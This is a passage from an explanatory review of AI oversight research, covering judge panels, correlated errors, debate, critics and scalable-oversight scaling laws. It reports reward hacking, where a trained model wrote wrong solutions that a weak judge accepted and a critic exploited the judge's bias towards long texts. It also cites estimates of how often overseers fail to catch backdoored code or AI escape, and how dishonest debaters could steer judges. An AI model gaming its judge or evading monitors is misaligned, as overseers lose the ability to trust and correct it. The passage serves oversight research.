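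Before they knew which tasks they could use AI for, the programmers forecast how long each would take with and without it. Overall, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. METR also gave outside experts a detailed description of the study and offered them up to $50 for an accurate forecast of its result. Machine learning experts expected a 38% cut, and economists expected 39%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

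The programmers' forecasts were off by 43 percentage points and the experts' by 57 or 58, which is weak evidence in favour of the programmers. It is weak because the programmers forecast the times for their own tasks, while the experts forecast a single overall result, which cannot show how well they could distinguish between cases. Both groups also got the direction of the effect wrong, so a panel combining them would have been confidently mistaken.

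After doing the work, METR's programmers still mistakenly believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. The students in Roy and colleagues' experiments only had to remember a duration they had just experienced, whereas the programmers had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken under the other condition, which nobody had observed.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to reduce task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

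METR considers these figures very weak evidence, and they are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. The original forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong for the earlier tools, but it falls within the range for the ten returning programmers, so it might have been about right for tools released months later.

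### What could carry over to AI

The basketball results are the least likely to carry over to language models, because they depend on physical skill. A journalist can watch free throws for 17 years without learning to shoot, but language models learn to write solutions largely by training on written solutions, so watching and doing are much less separate for them. The two are still somewhat separate, since the models in Davidson and colleagues' experiments could recognise new facts before they could produce them.

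Berg's laboratory result looks easier to transfer to language models because it came from a brief exercise rather than years in a job. A model could generate a few ideas of its own before ranking other people's. Unlike a judge that solves the question first, Berg's creators had no answer of their own to defend or be misled by. The exercise makes most sense for open-ended work, where a good idea can look unlike earlier ones, and less for maths problems with a single answer. It would also be easy to run the same model in both roles and include novel ideas that fail, which would show whether the exercise improves judgement or only makes the model favour novel ideas.

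The effect of undeserved success may also carry over to AI models. A creator whose poor act happens to please the audience is much like a model rewarded for reaching a right answer through a faulty argument, and Shao and colleagues found that such models judge proofs poorly.

Concern for careers and reputations may affect how people judge. Grant reviewers may benefit when their field gets more money, and committee members may work harder to impress distinguished colleagues. A language model has no field to promote and no colleagues to impress, so we can't assume that it will show the same bias or make the same extra effort. But training can create a similar conflict of interest if a model is rewarded for work that it also judges. Language models also show a preference for similar work, even though they have no careers. The Italian professors had to give up their own work in order to judge,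 but a language model doesn't, because developers can run another copy of it for the price of the computing power.

Participants' knowledge of themselves may be the hardest advantage to reproduce in an AI. The students in Roy and colleagues' experiment could draw on years of experience of how quickly they work. An AI agent that starts each task without memory of earlier ones has only whatever its training taught it about its own abilities. Developers could give it a record of its past successes and failures, but Buehler and colleagues' students had such a record too, and mostly ignored it until someone made them apply it to the task at hand.

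## Choosing the members of an oversight team

A developer who wants models to check another model's work can pick the model that is best at the task, train a model specifically to judge, or have several different models vote. No study has compared all three on the same work, so the developer has to rely on separate experiments that each tested only one or two.

### The case for each kind of team

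The simplest option is to use the strongest solver as the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better judges, and an off-the-shelf model needs no extra training. One good judge may also be enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models vote on four sets of questions, and the best single model roughly matched the vote on one set and beat it on the other three. The main objection is that the strongest solver is often the model that needs checking, or one that makes the same mistakes. A developer also needs labelled answers to identify the best judge, because solving ability is only a rough guide.

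The argument for a dedicated judge is that it can be trained to judge. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, practice at judging made small models better judges on average, while practice at solving hardly helped. V and colleagues report that models only prompted to judge often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than models trained for it. But they warn that a trained judge may learn superficial cues that happened to go with right answers in its training data, and that judges that output just a score tend to work only in a narrow domain. A dedicated judge also goes out of date if the performer keeps improving, as Li and colleagues' frozen judge did.

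A varied panel can catch errors that a single judge would miss, but only if its members make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that capable models often make similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Weak members can also outvote a strong one.

Having each member both do the task and judge it wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since Berg's circus professionals who did both jobs forecast less accurately than full-time creators.

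### Two judges with different weaknesses

The two example judges from earlier sections show what a small panel can gain. The reading judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones. The solving judge, with *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 88% of wrong ones. Suppose their errors are independent, so when one misjudges an answer, the other is no more likely to misjudge it.

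If both judges must accept an answer, the pair accepts 54% of right answers (0.9 × 0.6) and rejects 94% of wrong ones, because both judges miss a mistake only 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.12). If one acceptance is enough, the pair rejects only 4% of right answers (0.1 × 0.4), but it also rejects only 44% of wrong ones (0.5 × 0.88).

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
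|---|---|---|---|
| Reading judge alone | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Solving judge alone | 60% | 88% | 74% |
| Both must accept | 54% | 94% | 74% |
| Either may accept | 96% | 44% | 70% |

Neither rule has a higher balanced accuracy than the solving judge alone, so adding the second judge mainly lets the developer choose which errors to make. Pairing two lenient judges would improve accuracy more. If two reading judges made independent errors and both had to accept an answer, they would accept 81% of right answers and reject 75% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 78%.

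To choose a rule, it helps to look at each combination of verdicts separately. These are the expected numbers for 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong:

| Verdicts | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 32.4 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Only the solving judge accepts | 3.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Only the reading judge accepts | 21.6 | 17.6 | 55% |
| Both reject | 2.4 | 17.6 | 12% |

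A group of answers is worth accepting if its ratio of right to wrong answers is higher than the harm of accepting a wrong answer divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. When the two errors are equally harmful, one judge's acceptance is enough, because even the answers that only the reading judge accepts are more often right than wrong. That might suit first drafts that a person will read anyway. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, both judges should have to accept, which suits code that could do damage. If it is more than 13.5 times as harmful, even two acceptances aren't enough.

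The developer could also send disagreements to a person. The judges disagree on about 45 of the 100 answers. If the person always decided correctly, about 5 errors would remain, and the person would do less than half the work of checking every answer.

All of this depends on the judges making independent errors. Suppose instead that the reading judge misses every mistake the solving judge misses, and that the solving judge rejects every right answer the reading judge rejects. Requiring both to accept then gives the same verdicts as the solving judge alone.

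### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much correlated errors shrink a panel. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and call the variance of this score *v*. The average score of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is instead

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

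That is the variance of a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges when *r* is 0.6 and about 2.8 when *r* is 0.2. Each added judge helps less than the one before, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 in the first case and 5 in the second.

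Kohli measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two sets of questions, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the more likely of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two replies.

| Questions | Effective number of judges | Vote of all nine | Best single judge | Predicted vote with independent errors |
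|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Only RewardBench tests judging in the usual sense, since the models answer questions themselves in the other three datasets. The answer key for those three was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may come from models reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. But RewardBench has definite answers, and its effective number was still the lowest of the four.

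Agreement among the nine models was weaker evidence than it looked because their errors were correlated. On MNLI, all nine gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Using models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation of any pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

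Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. This is a reason to check whether a panel becomes more uniform when every member solves the question first, which Kohli didn't test.

Other panels have the same problem to different degrees. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat each of its members, so even two or three effective votes can be worth having. Asking one model repeatedly is much less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, juries of copies of a Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At 0.95, five copies are equivalent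 to 1.04 independent judges.

Kohli recommends calculating the effective number for any panel and treating its results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. Five judges fall below this threshold when their average correlation is above 0.25. The limit drops to 0.125 for nine judges, so a panel can fail the test because somebody added a harmless extra member. Comparing the panel with its best member on a small labelled sample is a more direct check, and it shows whether the developer needs a panel.

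### Giving better judges more weight

Simple voting gives every verdict equal weight, but verdicts are rarely equally informative. When the solving judge accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 5 (0.60 / 0.12), but when the reading judge accepts one, they are multiplied by only 1.8 (0.90 / 0.50). A rejection by the reading judge divides the odds by 5, while one by the solving judge divides them by only 2.2. If the judges' errors are independent, multiplying these factors is the best way to combine their verdicts.

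The difficulty is that developers seldom know their judges' error rates. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimate them mostly without labels, using a method called Weaver:

1. Weaver turns every judge's scores into accept or reject and drops judges that appear to be of little use.
2. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, gives the overall share of right answers.
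3. Weaver counts how often each pair of judges agrees. Accurate judges agree often because they are tracking the same truth, while a judge that guesses agrees with the others only by luck. From these counts, Weaver works out error rates that would explain the whole pattern.
4. It uses those rates to weight the verdicts and picks the answer most likely to be right.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions, and 33 judges with up to 72 billion parameters assessed them. The table gives the average share of questions for which each method picked a right answer:

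| Method | Right answer picked |
|---|---|
| First answer, no judging | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

In Weaver, averaging ten judges was worse than using one, but weighting them came close to perfect judging. This is hard to reconcile with Kohli's results, where weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Weaver even assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct answer, which Kohli's data contradict.

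Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the contrast, although no one has tested this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' judges differed in success rate by as much as 37.5 points, so ignoring the bad ones could help a lot. Kohli's nine models all had error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so reweighting them could help only a little. Weaver also had 100 answers to choose from and only needed to rank one right answer first, while Kohli's panel had to get each question right in a single vote.

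A single small model can also be trained to replace a panel. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on held-out questions while using 0.03% of the compute. This dedicated judge is far too small to solve most of the questions it assesses. It probably repeats any mistakes the panel's members shared, and it may need retraining for new kinds of questions.

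### Finding the best model with weak judges

A panel may also have to pick the best of several models without knowing which answers are right. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when judges can do this without any labels.

Even a weak judge can rank models correctly using right-or-wrong verdicts. If it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and at the same rates for every model, then a model with more right answers will have more answers accepted. The reading judge, for example, shrinks the gap between a strong performer and a weak one but still ranks them correctly. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking can still be recovered if judges treat only their own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four models.

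With three or more grades, the order can be impossible to recover, however much data there is. Suppose a judge grades work from 1 to 3 and gives two models these marks:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 40% |

If the judge is harsh and gives a third of top-quality work a 2, the true averages are 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. If it is lenient and gives a third of the worst work a 2, they are 1.9 for A and 1.8 for B. The marks are the same in both cases, so they don't show which model is better.

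Accept-or-reject verdicts are therefore safer for ranking models without labels. This is an inference from the theorem, and it holds only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. It does not apply to judges that favour models similar to themselves.

### Debate as a division of labour

Debate separates doing a task from judging it. In the original proposal (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides who is right. The judge only has to follow the dispute, because the debaters do the hard work. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

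In two studies from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. Debate worked better in experiments in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but part of that gain came from passing on information. Debate helped much less when judges could see everything the debaters could.

In more recent results, accuracy depends heavily on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. Every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

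Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific and technical topics and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group's gain was statistically significant, but the percentages imply that the group had only 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than a coin flip.

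AI judges without planted beliefs started much higher and didn't reliably improve. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't quite significant.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should discuss a debate before deciding. Among people, voting without discussion raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%, and discussion added nothing. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Discussion helped only a panel of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

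Conformity seems to explain this. In three-judge panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it 25.8% of the time. The researchers had told some judges to hold false beliefs, which may have made those judges unusually stubborn. Still, collecting votes before any discussion takes little effort, and Carro and colleagues' results support it for both people and models.

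### What a critic adds

A debate can be about a single proposed solution. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the answer. This was compared with consultancy, which used the same solver but no critic. Scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers. The first three pairs worked on programming and the other two on abstract grid puzzles.

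| Debater | Judge | Debater can solve | Judge can solve | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain who benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of its problems and gained almost nothing. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points.)

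Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the model had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. They recommend testing both conditions before using debate. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it covered five critic–judge pairs and the same two failed both conditions.

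Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the useful team that needs the least compute has a solver, a critic that responds once, and a judge. But in the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could have made it the judge instead. Keeping a weaker judge makes sense mainly when the developer has more reason to trust it than to trust the stronger critic, as is usual in scalable oversight.

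Critics may be more useful in training, where a performer has time to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. The fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and it received more reward as a critic when fewer of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution.

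With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time as a result. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this but left less room for complicated objections.

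### Judges weaker than the performer

How far behind can an overseer fall? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

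A player has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general rating, so the researchers fitted a curve relating the two. The curve is flat for models too weak to play, then rises, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

They then estimated the overseer's chances against a model 400 points ahead in general ability:

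| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot code with a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better only because a judge that guesses is right half the time. The estimate is barely above that.

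These figures already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help in games where overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. Where the overseen model has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is usually best.

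On most of the debate questions, more capable models were better at judging but no better at misleading a judge, which supports using the most capable judge available. In Backdoor Code, however, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. The percentages are rough guides at best, because the researchers instructed the models to deceive and measured general ability by popularity in a public chatbot ranking. The games also varied only the overseer's general ability, not whether it could do the task it was overseeing.

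### When no judge can do the task

Solving the problem first doesn't help when nobody on the team can solve it. With *p* = 0, the solving judge rejects every right answer, so its balanced accuracy is (1 − *c*) / 2, which is at most 50%.

Judging by reading also gets harder as right answers become rare. If only 1% of the answers to a very hard problem are right, an answer that the reading judge accepts has a 1.8% chance of being right. Even if three such judges with independent errors all accept it, the chance is only 5.6%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver had trouble picking out the few right answers among the many wrong ones on problems from a 2024 maths olympiad contest for AI.

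People's approval can't replace an answer key here either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this point about research tasks that are hard to supervise, and considers two alternatives. Developers can train models on easier tasks and rely on the training carrying over to harder ones, or they can break a hard task into parts that people can judge. The first means trusting performance on the hard tasks that nobody can measure directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the second as the basic idea of scalable oversight, and gives the example of people who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run.

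There is some evidence that a team can do better than any of its members. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working unaided.

Breaking an argument into steps isn't enough by itself, because the judge's errors add up. A judge that is right about each step 95% of the time gets all 20 steps of an argument right only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent. Debate could avoid this by having the critic point to a single faulty step, so that the judge has to be right only once. But the critic has to find that step, and it won't if it has the same blind spot as the solver.

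The solvers can also try to settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, with a judge weaker than the solvers. They used only expert-level questions on which two solvers disagreed and one was right. In the standard debate, each solver had to defend its first answer, and the judge was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. In the new procedure, the solvers looked for the exact point of disagreement and could change their answers, and the judge was right 62.1% of the time.

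Most of that gain need not come from better judging. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer the solvers agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. Suppose the solvers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 26% and stay divided in 24%. A judge that tosses a coin over the remaining disagreements is right 62% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove a similar point, that when the solvers usually reach agreement, the result depends much more on them than on the judge.

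This arrangement works well only if the solvers are honest, because the judge will accept a wrong answer that both of them support. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason in good faith. A team that can't assume this has to keep an adversarial critic, even though a weak judge may learn little from the argument.

Human judges also make mistakes that follow patterns. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats this as a weak point of debate. Asking a judge again or adding more judges will correct many random mistakes, but not those caused by a bias all the judges share. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of claim, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it.
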